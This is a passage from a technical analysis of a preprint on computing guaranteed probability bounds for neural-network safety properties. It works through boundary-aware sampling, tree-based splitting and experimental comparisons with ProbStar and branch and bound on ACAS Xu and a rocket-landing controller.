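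In step 2, a batch with both safe and unsafe inputs proves that the boundary passes through the box. If the batch has only one kind, the boundary may still cut off a corner that no sample landed in. If that corner takes up 1% of the box, 100 uniform samples all miss it with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Li and colleagues list such boxes as a weakness of the method, because separating the corner from the rest takes many splits. They are considering a way to shrink such a box directly to a part that is purely safe or unsafe.

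Step 7 picks the most probable undecided box because the gap $U - L$ is the sum of the undecided boxes' probabilities, so deciding that box can reduce the gap the most. For the ACAS Xu networks, Li and colleagues use 1,000 samples in the first round and 100 in each later one, with trees of depth 5. Such a tree has up to $2^5 = 32$ leaves, so in the later rounds a full tree has about three samples per leaf.

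### Why the interval is valid wherever the samples fall

The limits come from the verdicts in step 6, as in ordinary branch and bound:

$$L = \sum_{R\ \text{safe}} P(R), \qquad U = 1 - \sum_{R\ \text{unsafe}} P(R),$$

where $P(R)$ is the probability that an input falls in box $R$. For independent inputs, this is the product of the probabilities of the box's intervals. The leaves of a tree cover the original box and overlap only in their shared faces, which have probability zero under any continuous distribution. So no input counts twice and none goes missing.

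The samples influence only where the cuts go. Suppose that a leaf contains 500 samples, all safe, and a tiny unsafe region that contains none of them. The margin is negative in that region, so any sound lower limit on the margin over the leaf is also negative, and the leaf stays undecided. Its probability counts towards the gap and not towards $L$. Badly placed samples can make the interval wide or the computation slow, but they can't make the interval wrong. Using the tree's prediction to classify each leaf would lose this guarantee.

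Apart from rounding errors in the bounds, the guarantee holds only if every box that the algorithm abandons counts as undecided. This matters because Li and colleagues filter out very small regions in their experiments, below $10^{-5}$ for ACAS Xu. In these experiments, they also stop earlier than step 8 specifies, once no single undecided box has a probability above $\varepsilon$. That condition is much weaker, since a thousand undecided boxes with a probability of $10^{-5}$ each still leave a gap of 0.01.

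The final undecided boxes are useful in themselves, because together they enclose the whole boundary.

Li and colleagues point out that their sampling treats the network as a black box, which lets the method handle activation functions other than ReLU. Steps 1 to 5 do treat the network this way, but step 6 needs the weights because it runs CROWN.

### How many samples survive the elimination

Step 3 is what makes the sampling boundary-aware, and the preprint gives a formula for it. The algorithm discards a sample of rank $r$ with probability $1 - e^{-r}$, so it keeps the sample with probability $e^{-r}$. If the closest sample has rank 0, it always survives. The next four survive with probabilities of about 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. For a batch of $m$ samples, the expected number of survivors is

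$$\sum_{r=0}^{m-1} e^{-r} = \frac{1 - e^{-m}}{1 - e^{-1}} \approx 1.58.$$

Batch size has almost no effect on the average number of samples kept, which is 1.58 for both a batch of ten and a batch of ten thousand. If ranks start from 1 instead, the average drops to 0.58, and about half of all batches keep no samples.

Larger batches give samples closer to the boundary. With uniform draws in the running example, the margin of the closest sample averages about 0.005 in size for batches of 100 and about 0.0005 for batches of 1,000. But collecting 1,000 survivors takes about 630 batches, or about 1,700 if ranks start from 1. With batches of 100, that is 63,000 or 172,000 evaluations. That many evaluations may be practical for a network with 300 ReLUs, especially as Li and colleagues report that total runtime depends heavily on the time spent in CROWN.

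The limit on attempts therefore determines how far the samples concentrate near the boundary. With a limit of 100, the algorithm would collect about 158 samples through the elimination and fill the other 842 places by plain random sampling. It is hard to judge from the experiments how much the elimination contributes, because the ablation (a comparison of versions with parts switched off) varies the mix of draws and the splitting rule but doesn't test the elimination alone.

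The formula may not be quite what Li and colleagues intended. They divide each distance by a scale $\sigma$ before taking the rank, which has no effect because dividing every distance by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. The scale would matter if the exponent contained the scaled distance itself, so that a sample was kept with probability $e^{-|g(x)|/\sigma}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this rule would keep about 200 of every 1,000 uniform samples in the running example, so one batch of 5,000 would be enough for the first round. It would keep samples from a broad band around the boundary, whereas the printed rule keeps only the few samples closest to the boundary in each batch. Li and colleagues' code is public, so anyone who wants to reuse the sampling step can check which rule it follows.

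### One split by hand

A regression tree divides the input space into boxes and approximates a function by a constant on each box. To build one, the algorithm considers every cut between neighbouring samples along each input variable. For each cut, it adds up the squared differences between each sample's value and the average value on its side. It makes the cut with the smallest total, then splits each side the same way until the tree reaches its maximum depth.

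Take the undecided strip from the running example, with $x_1$ in [0.4, 0.8] and $x_2$ in [0, 1], and suppose that the sampling step has returned six inputs close to the boundary:

| Sample | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.79 | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| E | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.53 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

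If the tree fits the margins, the squared error before any cut is 0.01435. A cut halfway between A and B, at $x_1 = 0.74$, puts B and D on the right. Their margins average −0.055, with an error of 0.00005. The other four average 0.02, with an error of 0.0068. The total of 0.00685 is the lowest for any cut of $x_1$. The best cut of $x_2$, at 0.75, separates F from the rest and leaves an error of 0.01192, so the tree cuts at $x_1 = 0.74$.

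On the right-hand part, interval bounds put the margin between −0.37 and −0.01, so the whole part is unsafe. Under a uniform distribution, the upper limit on the safe share falls from 0.8 to 0.74 and the gap from 0.4 to 0.34. Halving either side of the strip did not prove any part safe or unsafe. This cut did better because of its position as well as its direction. It falls between samples A and B, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

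Sampling near the boundary matters for this kind of tree because it changes where the tree cuts. On the bottom edge of the square, for example, the margin is $0.73 - x_1$. If uniform samples cover the whole edge, the squared error is smallest for a cut at 0.5, the same cut as ordinary halving, because squared error depends on how much the margin varies and not on its sign. If the samples come only from the band where the margin is between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, $x_1$ lies between 0.63 and 0.83, and the best cut is at 0.73, exactly on the boundary.

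A tree fitted to labels (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) rather than margins would cut the bottom edge next to 0.73 even with uniform samples, because that cut leaves no error. Concentrating the samples would then only make the cut's position more precise. On the six samples above, the labels give the same cut as the margins.

### Long sides and when to favour them

Squared error alone can produce long, thin boxes, and these tend to have loose bounds. Li and colleagues therefore divide the error of each candidate cut by a power of the length of the side it cuts:

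$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{squared error after the cut}}{w^{\alpha}},$$

where $w$ is the length of that side and the exponent $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the slope of the same name in CROWN. The lowest score wins, so a larger $\alpha$ favours cuts across long sides. (The preprint's appendix describes the term as penalizing cuts across large dimensions, which is the opposite of what division does. Its stated purpose, to keep boxes from becoming elongated, agrees with the formula.)

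In the strip, $x_1$ has a side of 0.4 and $x_2$ a side of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores are $0.00685/0.4 = 0.0171$ for the cut at $x_1 = 0.74$ and 0.0119 for the cut at $x_2 = 0.75$. The tree would choose the second cut, which has the lower score, and neither part would be settled. With $\alpha$ below about 0.6, it would choose the first. After searching over many settings, Li and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.05$ for both of their main benchmarks, ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller. At that value, making a side ten times as long lowers its score by only about 11%, so length matters mainly when two cuts would otherwise have nearly equal scores.

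They also let the algorithm begin with plain cuts across the longest side and switch to the score later. *Closing the Loop* points out that the longest-side rule takes almost no computation but does not account for how the network depends on each input. An alternative, smart branching, scores each input by a quick estimate of how much a split would improve the bounds. The tree can place its cuts more freely than either rule, but its squared error measures only how the margin varies among the samples, and the bounds may be loose for other reasons.

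Suppose that two neurons both pass on $x_2$ and the output subtracts one from the other. The margin then doesn't depend on $x_2$, so no set of samples can show that cutting $x_2$ would help. But interval bounds ignore the cancellation, and only cutting $x_2$ reduces the resulting error. CROWN cancels the two terms if both ReLUs stay on, though its bounds are still loose wherever ReLUs switch. Making some cuts across long sides protects against such cases.

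A threshold $\beta$ between 0 and 1 controls the switch. According to the preprint, longest-side cuts continue "until the hull probability reaches threshold $\beta$". This seems to be the total probability of the boxes already settled, which starts at 0 and rises, because Li and colleagues label a threshold of 0 as immediate activation and 0.75 as late. If it were the probability of a single box, which can only fall as the algorithm cuts the box, a high threshold should cause an early switch. One result from their ablation also fits the settled-box reading. For the rocket-landing controller, thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all gave the same average gap as longest-side cuts throughout, 0.92, which would happen if the settled share never reached 0.25.

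The splitting rule also affects whether the algorithm finishes. Li and colleagues argue, as for standard branch and bound, that the volume of the undecided boxes converges to zero, so the gap eventually falls below any tolerance. That argument needs every side of a box to shrink, which halving the longest side ensures. A tree, however, can keep cutting the same input or cut thin slices off the edge of a box, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ the score does little to prevent this. The algorithm might then run forever, but the interval it had computed so far would still be valid.

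### A small margin is not a small distance

Step 3 is supposed to rank samples by how close they are to the boundary. The margin measures something else, namely how far the output is from violating the property. How the two relate depends on the slope. For a small step $\delta$ away from an input $x$,

$$g(x + \delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta,$$

where the gradient $\nabla g(x)$ lists the slopes of the margin in each input direction. To reach the boundary, the step must make the right-hand side zero, so $|\nabla g(x) \cdot \delta| = |g(x)|$. The product on the left is at most $\|\nabla g(x)\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it reaches this value when the step points straight along the gradient or against it. The shortest step to the boundary therefore has a length of about

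$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

In the running example, the slope is 1 below the fold and about 1.12 above it, so ranking by margin and ranking by distance give nearly the same result. They come apart when the slope varies more. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1 and the margin

$$g(x) = 0.1\,(x - 0.2) - 2.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7).$$

The margin rises gently from zero at $x = 0.2$ to 0.05 at $x = 0.7$, then drops steeply and reaches zero again at $x = 0.725$. Three inputs show what can happen:

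| Input $x$ | Margin | Slope | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.71 | 0.030 | −2 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.69 | 0.049 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.035 |

Ranking by margin places 0.40 closer to the boundary than 0.71, although it is 13 times as far away. The corrected estimate is right for both. It is badly wrong at 0.69 because it extrapolates the gentle slope there, but the ReLU switches on just to the right. The correction is reliable only if no ReLU switches state between the input and the boundary.

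Selecting samples by margin also spreads them unevenly. The inputs with a margin of at most 0.01 in absolute value span a length of 0.2 around the gentle crossing but only 0.01 around the steep one, so a uniform batch will have twenty times as many candidates around the gentle crossing. In more dimensions, the width of the band around each part of the boundary is likewise inversely proportional to the slope there.

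When a verifier's bounds are loose, a small margin makes a box hard to settle even at some distance from the boundary, so the extra samples this bias puts there may help to place the cuts. Where CROWN's bounds are exact, the extra samples are wasted.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) studies when a classifier's output margin, the difference between its two highest scores, can replace distance to the decision boundary. It calls a classifier margin-consistent if both quantities rank inputs in the same order. In the last layer's feature space, the boundary between two classes is flat, and the distance to it is the score difference divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, as in the formula above. If this length is the same for every pair of classes, the score difference is proportional to the distance in feature space. Whether it also ranks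 inputs by their distance in the input space depends on the earlier layers.

When a property has several inequalities, the choice of units can change which inputs seem closest to the boundary. The preprint gives no rule for combining the inequalities into one distance, although its benchmarks need one. One property of the rocket-landing controller requires either the engine angle $\phi$ or the side thrust $F_S$ to be negative when the rocket leans to one side. Since one of the two is enough, a natural margin is the larger of $-\phi$ and $-F_S$. If one input gives $\phi = -0.01$ radians and $F_S = 0.3$, and another gives $\phi = 0.2$ radians and $F_S = -0.05$, their margins are 0.01 and 0.05, so the first seems closer to the boundary. With $\phi$ in degrees, the first margin becomes 0.57 and the order reverses, although the network behaves the same.

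Dividing by the gradient also removes this dependence. Switching from radians to degrees multiplies both the angle and its gradient by 57.3, so their ratio stays the same. Applying the correction to each inequality separately expresses all of them as distances in input space. This requires computing one gradient per inequality. The result still depends on the units of the inputs, so it makes sense to rescale them if they range over very different intervals.

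### Moving samples onto the boundary

The same derivation gives a direction as well as a length. Instead of drawing many inputs and discarding most of them, an algorithm can move each input to where the linear approximation of the margin is zero:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|^2}\,\nabla g(x).$$

In *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) use this step, a form of Newton's method, to place points on the decision boundaries of classifiers and on surfaces that a network represents as its zero set. They start from random points and repeat the step 10 to 20 times. They prove that for a linear function, a single step leads to the nearest point of the zero set.

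In the running example, the input $(0.5, 0.5)$ has margin 0.18 and gradient $(-1, -0.5)$. The step moves it by $(0.144, 0.072)$ to $(0.644, 0.572)$, exactly on the boundary. From $(0.9, 0.45)$, where the margin is −0.195, the step crosses the fold at $x_2 = 0.4$ and ends at $(0.744, 0.372)$. The margin there is −0.014 and the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so a second step reaches the boundary at $(0.73, 0.372)$.

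Each step requires one evaluation and one gradient, which together take a small multiple of the compute of one evaluation. Ten to twenty steps therefore use compute in the same range as the 63 evaluations per survivor that the printed elimination rule needs with batches of 100, and they usually end much closer to the boundary. The steps require gradients, which a verifier that runs CROWN can compute because it already has the weights.

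Atzmon and colleagues note that the method may fail to find a zero, and that the zeros it does find can be far from the starting point. In the one-input example, the input 0.69 lies 0.035 from the boundary at 0.725, but the step takes it in the other direction, to the boundary at 0.2. A step can also leave the region under study. In the running example, $(0, 0.9)$ moves to $(0.384, 1.092)$, above the unit square. Where the margin is flat, the gradient is zero and the step isn't defined.

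Small gradients occur in practice. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses a gradient-based attack to estimate distances to decision boundaries. In networks trained well past their best test performance, inputs far from the boundary increasingly had tiny gradients, many of which were computed as zero, and the attack became much less effective. These were gradients of the training loss, which flattens out wherever a classifier is very confident. The gradient of the margin need not vanish there, so the finding suggests a possible problem for the Newton step but does not test it directly.

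Even when every point reaches the boundary, the points may bunch together. Researchers who represent three-dimensional shapes with neural networks have run into this problem, because they need samples that cover a whole surface. Ideally, their networks output the signed distance to the surface, so margin and distance coincide and each step leads to the nearest surface point. But *3D Neural Sculpting (3DNS)* (2022) reports that uniform starting points can still end up quite unevenly spread. It moves each point a short random distance along the surface, projects it back with Newton steps and uses the result as the next set of samples. In its experiments, this procedure spread the points more evenly. *Iso-Points* (2020), which also aims to cover the surface evenly, takes at most ten Newton steps.

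When the steps fail, Atzmon and colleagues suggest using gradient descent on the margin's absolute value, or searching for a zero of the margin along the line to a known adversarial example. They describe these alternatives as less efficient but sometimes more robust. Li and colleagues' algorithm could use a similar line search without gradients, because after the check in step 2 it has at least one safe and one unsafe input to bisect between.

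Samples exactly on the boundary would be useless for fitting the tree, because their margins are all zero and leave no squared error for a cut to reduce. The tree needs samples on both sides, and one way to get them is to step a short distance $t$ from each boundary point along the gradient and the same distance against it. At the boundary point $(0.73, 0.2)$ in the running example, $t = 0.02$ gives a safe sample at $(0.71, 0.2)$ and an unsafe one at $(0.75, 0.2)$. A smaller $t$ locates the boundary more precisely but also puts the cut closer to it, which leaves the bounds less slack for settling the boxes on either side.

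## Experiments that compare guaranteed bounds

Li and colleagues tested their tree-based algorithm on networks with five and nine inputs. The two methods they compared it with also return guaranteed bounds on the probability of safe behaviour, so they compared interval width and computation time. Their ablation suggests that most of the gain comes from the splitting rule, but it did not include a version that keeps samples far from the boundary.

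### How ProbStar works

The main competitor, ProbStar, follows the network's on-off patterns instead of cutting the input region into boxes. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a ProbStar by a centre $c$, a matrix $V$, a set of linear constraints $A\alpha \le d$ and a normal distribution for the variables $\alpha$. It represents all points $c + V\alpha$ for which $\alpha$ satisfies the constraints, and its probability is

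$$\Pr(A\alpha \le d), \qquad \alpha \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma).$$

An affine layer with weights $W$ and constant $b$ turns $c$ into $Wc + b$ and $V$ into $WV$, and leaves the constraints unchanged. A ReLU that can be either on or off within a set splits the set in two, and each part gets one extra constraint. Each output set therefore corresponds to a single on-off pattern of the ReLUs. Adding the condition for unsafe behaviour as a further constraint gives the unsafe part of each set, and the probabilities of these parts add up to the total probability of unsafe behaviour.

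In the running example, only the second ReLU can switch, so there are two sets, one below $x_2 = 0.4$ and one above. Their unsafe parts are the rectangle of area 0.108 and the trapezium of area 0.252. If the inputs are uniform instead of normal, the method gives exactly 0.36. Boxes can only approach this value, because part of the boundary slopes.

The drawback is the large number of sets. *StarV*, a paper by Tran, Choi and colleagues on the tool that implements ProbStar, reports 376,352 output sets for ACAS Xu network 1-6 and property P2. The exact computation took 21 minutes on 16 processor cores. The tool can save time by dropping every intermediate set whose probability is below a threshold. A threshold of $10^{-5}$ left 4,874 output sets and cut the time to under four minutes. But because the dropped sets could be unsafe, the upper limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour rose from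 about 0.00001 to 0.054.

ProbStar also needs piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. Unlike a box, a set with arbitrary linear constraints has no simple formula for its probability under a normal distribution.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Property P2 restricts the score for "clear of conflict", the advice that no manoeuvre is necessary. Li and colleagues checked it on nine of the 45 networks with normally distributed inputs. Both methods discarded regions with a probability below $10^{-5}$ and counted them as undecided. The times are for parallel runs:

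| Network | Tree method: limits | Gap | Seconds | ProbStar: limits | Gap | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.9847–1.0000 | 0.015 | 47 | 0.9337–0.9972 | 0.063 | 316 |
| 2-2 | 0.9241–0.9916 | 0.068 | 241 | 0.8925–0.9804 | 0.088 | 430 |
| 2-9 | 0.9540–0.9999 | 0.046 | 249 | 0.8796–0.9997 | 0.120 | 747 |
| 3-1 | 0.9233–0.9721 | 0.049 | 190 | 0.9139–0.9695 | 0.056 | 274 |
| 3-6 | 0.9150–0.9822 | 0.067 | 360 | 0.8797–0.9792 | 0.100 | 577 |
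| 3-7 | 0.9236–0.9999 | 0.076 | 386 | 0.9116–0.9977 | 0.086 | 465 |
| 4-1 | 0.9617–1.0000 | 0.038 | 155 | 0.9150–0.9990 | 0.084 | 347 |
| 4-7 | 0.9134–0.9793 | 0.066 | 382 | 0.8785–0.9792 | 0.101 | 436 |
| 5-3 | 0.9734–1.0000 | 0.027 | 81 | 0.9540–1.0000 | 0.046 | 145 |

The tree method has a smaller gap than ProbStar on every network, averaging 0.050 against 0.083. All of this gain comes from the lower limit. The tree method's upper limit is looser than ProbStar's on eight of the nine networks and equal on the ninth.

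This is probably because the two methods divide the input region differently. ProbStar splits wherever a ReLU switches, even deep inside safe areas, so many safe pieces shrink below the threshold and count as undecided. A box can be safe as a whole even if it contains many on-off patterns. On the unsafe side, ProbStar follows the boundary exactly within each pattern, while boxes leave a margin along it.

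Part of each gap arises because a normal distribution extends to infinity, and a method that works on a bounded region has to cut it off somewhere. Tran and colleagues report that their input region for P2 contains a probability of 0.986574, which matches cutting off each of the five inputs at three standard deviations ($0.9973^5 \approx 0.9866$). The remaining 0.0134 stays undecided however finely an algorithm splits the region.

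Li and colleagues suggest using a region with a probability above 99.999%, but they seem to have used the smaller one. None of their lower limits for ACAS Xu exceeds 0.9866, and two of them, from a later test on networks with tanh activation, come within about 0.0002 of that value. If they did use the smaller region, the average undecided share inside it is 0.037 for the tree method and 0.069 for ProbStar. The difference is larger on network 1-6, where the shares are 0.002 and 0.050.

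ProbStar's upper limit of 0.9972 on network 1-6 is suspicious. It means that unsafe behaviour has a probability of at least 0.0028, but the exact run by Tran and colleagues gave about 0.000009, which is about 300 times less. The inputs seem to be the same, since their run with the $10^{-5}$ threshold implies a lower limit of 0.9327, close to the 0.9337 in the table. The exact value is also questionable, because at that probability ten million random samples should contain about 90 unsafe inputs, and their sampling estimate corresponds to four. Either way, ProbStar's advantage in the upper limit may not be real on this network.

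### Is the comparison with ProbStar fair?

The tree method ran in parallel on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, while ProbStar can only run in parallel on a CPU. Without parallel computing, the tree method took between 124 and 1,818 seconds and ProbStar took between 1,307 and 6,716. The tree method was faster on every network, by a factor of 2.3 to 23, so the graphics card is probably not the only reason for its speed.

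The accuracy of the ProbStar times is unclear. On all nine networks, the printed sequential time is 8.996 times the parallel time. This ratio would vary more if the times had been measured separately, so one column was probably calculated from the other.

Li and colleagues chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6, which is also in the results and is where their method did best. Without that network, their average gap rises to 0.055, still below ProbStar's 0.085, so the tuning doesn't account for the advantage.

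A bigger issue is that the comparison uses ProbStar only in its approximate mode, at a single threshold. The exact mode leaves nothing undecided inside the input region, and on network 1-6 it took 21 minutes. It isn't always practical, though. Tran and colleagues report times of up to two hours for a single query, in results that include approximate runs. Still, someone who can wait an hour might prefer ProbStar to the tree method. Running both methods at several thresholds and plotting gap against time would show where one overtakes the other.

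### Is the branch-and-bound baseline too weak?

The second competitor is branch and bound that always halves the longest side. It reached the two-hour time limit on all nine ACAS Xu networks, and Li and colleagues report no bounds for it. This omission makes the method look worse than it is, because branch and bound has a valid interval at every moment, including when it reaches the time limit.

They do report such intervals for a second set of nine networks, which they trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks but with tanh instead of ReLU. Within the 1,800-second time limit, the tree method finished on all nine, in 60 to 1,339 seconds, with gaps from 0.0135 to 0.078. The baseline finished on only two, and its gaps ranged from 0.0155 to 0.232.

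On the two networks that both methods finished, the tree method was 17 and 21 times as fast. On network 3-7, it gave a proven lower limit of 0.055 on the probability of unsafe behaviour. The baseline's upper limit stayed at 1.0000 on every network, so the tree method can improve the upper limit as well, at least against this baseline.

However, the ablation includes a version of the tree algorithm that, like the baseline, always cuts across the longest side. On the ordinary ACAS Xu networks, that version finished in 279 seconds on average, with an average gap of 0.065, while the baseline took over two hours. One possible reason is that a tree of depth 5 produces up to 32 boxes, which a graphics card can bound in one pass, whereas a single halving produces two. The preprint doesn't say how many boxes the baseline processed at a time.

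Li and colleagues cite Boetius and colleagues for the baseline, but the solver in the cited paper does more than the baseline. In the January 2025 version, it takes a batch of the most probable undecided boxes at once and bounds them with CROWN. It supports longest-side cuts, but all the reported experiments use smart branching, with estimates from interval arithmetic rather than samples.

Boetius and colleagues also tested P2, though on other ACAS Xu networks and with uniform inputs. On a desktop computer without a graphics card, the gap shrank as follows:

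| Network | Exact unsafe share | Gap after 10 seconds | Gap after 1 minute | Gap after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.0143 | 0.0275 | 0.0165 | 0.0063 |
| 4-9 | 0.0015 | 0.0331 | 0.0155 | 0.0021 |
| 5-8 | 0.0220 | 0.0323 | 0.0155 | 0.0060 |

The exact values come from another solver, which took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network. After one minute, the gaps are about 0.016. They can't be compared directly with the tree method's average of 0.037 inside the input region, because the networks and input distribution differ. Still, a branch-and-bound solver with a good splitting rule doesn't need two hours to give a useful answer. Nobody has published a test of the tree method against that branch-and-bound solver.

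In other tests, the solver took an average of 21 seconds per problem on 125 robustness problems for ACAS Xu network 1-1. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, had taken 33 minutes per problem on better hardware. More inputs slow the solver down considerably. On a fairness benchmark built from census data, it solved every problem with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes but took more than an hour with eight. Network size made little difference on this benchmark, even with 10,000 neurons.

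The solver also avoids two problems of the tree method. It accepts unbounded input regions and keeps cutting off bounded parts, so it doesn't give up a fixed 0.0134 at the start. Smart branching alone comes with no proof that the gap closes, but Boetius and colleagues prove that it does if every $k$-th level of cuts splits the longest side. The tree method could use the same rule, since its score can also pass over an input forever.

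These methods all get their guarantees from bounds on whole sets, whereas *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) gets its guarantee from samples. A probability box is a pair of limits on a cumulative distribution function, used here when the input distribution is only partly known. The method covers the input probability box with samples and passes them through a ReLU network. The paper proves that a dense enough covering gives error bounds on the result. It tests the method on ACAS Xu, both as a verifier and as a check on how loose an earlier set-based method was. The guarantee requires samples that cover the inputs densely, so samples gathered only near the safety boundary would not be enough. Boundary-aware sampling can leave large areas without samples because CROWN checks them.

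### The rocket lander

The rocket-landing controller has nine inputs and 100 ReLUs. Li and colleagues tested two networks on two properties, which require the controller to correct a tilt to the right or to the left. They started with 9,000 samples and used 900 in each later round. Both methods discarded regions with a probability below $10^{-3}$, a hundred times the threshold for ACAS Xu.

| Network and property | Tree method: gap | Seconds | ProbStar: gap | Seconds |
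|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, right tilt | 0.652 | 34 | 0.715 | 141 |
| 0, left tilt | 0.265 | 24 | 0.832 | 225 |
| 1, right tilt | 0.231 | 19 | 0.554 | 225 |
| 1, left tilt | 0.079 | 13 | 0.357 | 117 |

(The preprint gives the same ProbStar time, 225.331 seconds, for two of the cases. This looks like a copying error.)

The tree method gives the narrowest interval in all four cases, but only one of those intervals is narrow enough to be of much use. With a gap of 0.65, we learn very little about how safe the controller is. For this benchmark, the preprint gives only the gaps, so readers can't tell which of the two bounds improved.

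The intervals are wide partly because the threshold is coarse. The algorithm stops processing a box once its probability drops below 0.001, so a gap of 0.65 consists of at least 650 such boxes. The runs ended within 34 seconds, which leaves plenty of time for a lower threshold. The gap would then shrink, but at an unknown rate.

The threshold especially limits longest-side cuts. Each halving roughly halves a box's probability, so about ten cuts bring it below 0.001. If the sides are of similar length, it takes nine of the ten cuts to halve every input once. The algorithm then abandons boxes that are still about half as wide as the whole region in every direction, and CROWN can decide few boxes of that size. For ACAS Xu, a threshold of $10^{-5}$ allows about 17 halvings, or three to four for each of the five inputs.

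### What the ablation shows

Li and colleagues varied two parts of the algorithm. One is the mix of uniform draws and draws from the input distribution. The other is the splitting rule, which was either longest-side cuts throughout or the tree's score (with longest-side cuts at the start for ACAS Xu). These are the average gaps:

| Uniform draws | Rocket, longest side | Rocket, tree score | ACAS Xu, longest side | ACAS Xu, tree score |
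|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9194 | 0.2466 | 0.0650 | 0.0341 |
| 75% | 0.9134 | 0.2371 | 0.0652 | 0.0340 |
| 50% | 0.9124 | 0.2705 | 0.0664 | 0.0344 |
| 25% | 0.9124 | 0.2576 | 0.0662 | 0.0350 |
| 0% | 0.9242 | 0.3294 | 0.0681 | 0.0368 |

With longest-side cuts, the mix hardly matters. Switching to the tree's score reduces the gap substantially, even when all draws are uniform. On the rocket lander, the gap falls from 0.919 to 0.247, and the best mix reduces it only slightly further, to 0.237. On ACAS Xu, it falls from 0.0650 to 0.0341, and the best mix reduces it by another 0.0001. Li and colleagues conclude that sampling "is not the main driver of accuracy".

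The preprint also calls a mix of both kinds of draws necessary for the final refinement, but the evidence for this is thin. Leaving out uniform draws altogether seems to hurt on the rocket lander, where the gap rises to 0.329. The other differences follow no clear pattern. For example, an even mix does worse than the mixes on either side of it. The preprint reports no repeated runs with different random draws, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

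The ablation also shows that the tuning didn't find the best mix. For the main ACAS Xu experiments, Li and colleagues used only draws from the input distribution. That mix had done best on network 1-6, but it has the largest average gap of the five. The setting they chose for the rocket lander, 25% uniform draws, also does slightly worse than uniform draws alone.

The gain on the rocket lander is so large partly because the threshold is coarse. The algorithm stops splitting a box after only about ten cuts, so a rule that separates a large safe part early has a big advantage over the longest-side rule, which halves every side in turn. With a lower threshold, longest-side cuts might narrow the gap somewhat, but they would need many more boxes.

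On ACAS Xu, the tree's score helps only after an initial phase of longest-side cuts. Li and colleagues tested different switching points with uniform draws:

| Settled share at which the score takes over | Average gap | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.0650 | 279 |
| 0.75 | 0.0341 | 212 |
| 0.50 | 0.0342 | 195 |
| 0.25 | 0.0378 | 211 |
| 0 (from the start) | 0.0610 | 349 |

Using the score from the start was barely better than never using it, and it took longer. The paper's explanation is that early cuts along the longest side keep the boxes from becoming elongated. On the rocket lander, however, the score helped only when it was used from the start. The paper attributes this difference to the number of inputs, but the two thresholds also differ, and separating the two explanations would require a test with the same threshold on both benchmarks.

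### Why the averages differ

With the settings of the main experiments, the ablation's ACAS Xu average is 0.0368, whereas the nine gaps in the main results average 0.0502. The difference of 0.0134 is exactly the probability that lies outside the input region, so the ablation almost certainly covers the same nine networks but counts only the undecided boxes inside the region.

Including the outside probability raises the longest-side version's gap from 0.0650 to 0.078, which is still slightly below ProbStar's 0.083. The algorithm is therefore about as good as ProbStar on this benchmark even without the tree's score.

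For the rocket lander, the main results average 0.307, while the ablation gives 0.258 for the same settings. Cutting off nine inputs at three standard deviations leaves out a probability of 0.024, which accounts for only about half the difference. The preprint does not explain the rest.

### The test that is missing

None of these comparisons shows whether keeping samples near the boundary helps, because the ablation lists no run without elimination. A footnote calls the uniform setting "Impurity-only", where impurity is the preprint's name for the tree's score, but the preprint doesn't specify whether elimination was off in that setting. If it was, the row would be the missing control and would suggest a benefit close to zero.

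The preprint claims that its strategy "greatly outperforms the method using uniform sampling", but none of its experiments test such a method. The branch-and-bound baseline draws no samples, and the uniform rows of the ablation use the same tree and, as far as the preprint shows, the same elimination.

On some of the networks, the elimination step may hardly have run, because it needs a batch with both safe and unsafe inputs. If the probability of unsafe behaviour on network 1-6 is about 0.000009, a first batch of 1,000 draws from the input distribution has a less than 1% chance of containing an unsafe input. Later batches come from smaller boxes and may find one, but most boxes on this network contain no unsafe inputs. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on this network, so they can have learned little about boundary-aware sampling from the tuning. The upper limits on the probability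 of safe behaviour for networks 2-9, 3-7, 4-1 and 5-3 are also above 0.9998, but the bounds are loose, so the true probabilities may be lower.

The elimination step would be easy to test on its own. Setting the limit on attempts to zero would fill the whole sample with ordinary draws and leave everything else unchanged. Networks 2-2, 3-1, 3-6 and 4-7 would be good test cases, because the tree method proved between 0.8% and 2.8% of their inputs unsafe. The settings should be chosen using networks outside the test, and each version should run many times with different random draws.

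In later rounds, elimination by the printed rule takes about 6,300 evaluations to collect 100 survivors, so two controls are necessary. One would fit the tree to 100 ordinary samples, to show what the position of the samples contributes. The other would fit it to 6,300 ordinary samples, to show whether elimination is a good use of the evaluations, because a tree with that many samples might place its cuts just as well without selection.

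Another version could use the tree to choose which side to cut but always cut that side in the middle. Samples close to the boundary should mainly improve the position of a cut, so if this version did equally well, the benefit would have to come from the choice of side. Smart branching chooses a side without samples, so adding it to the test would show whether samples are needed to make that choice.

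## Statistical guarantees from uniform samples

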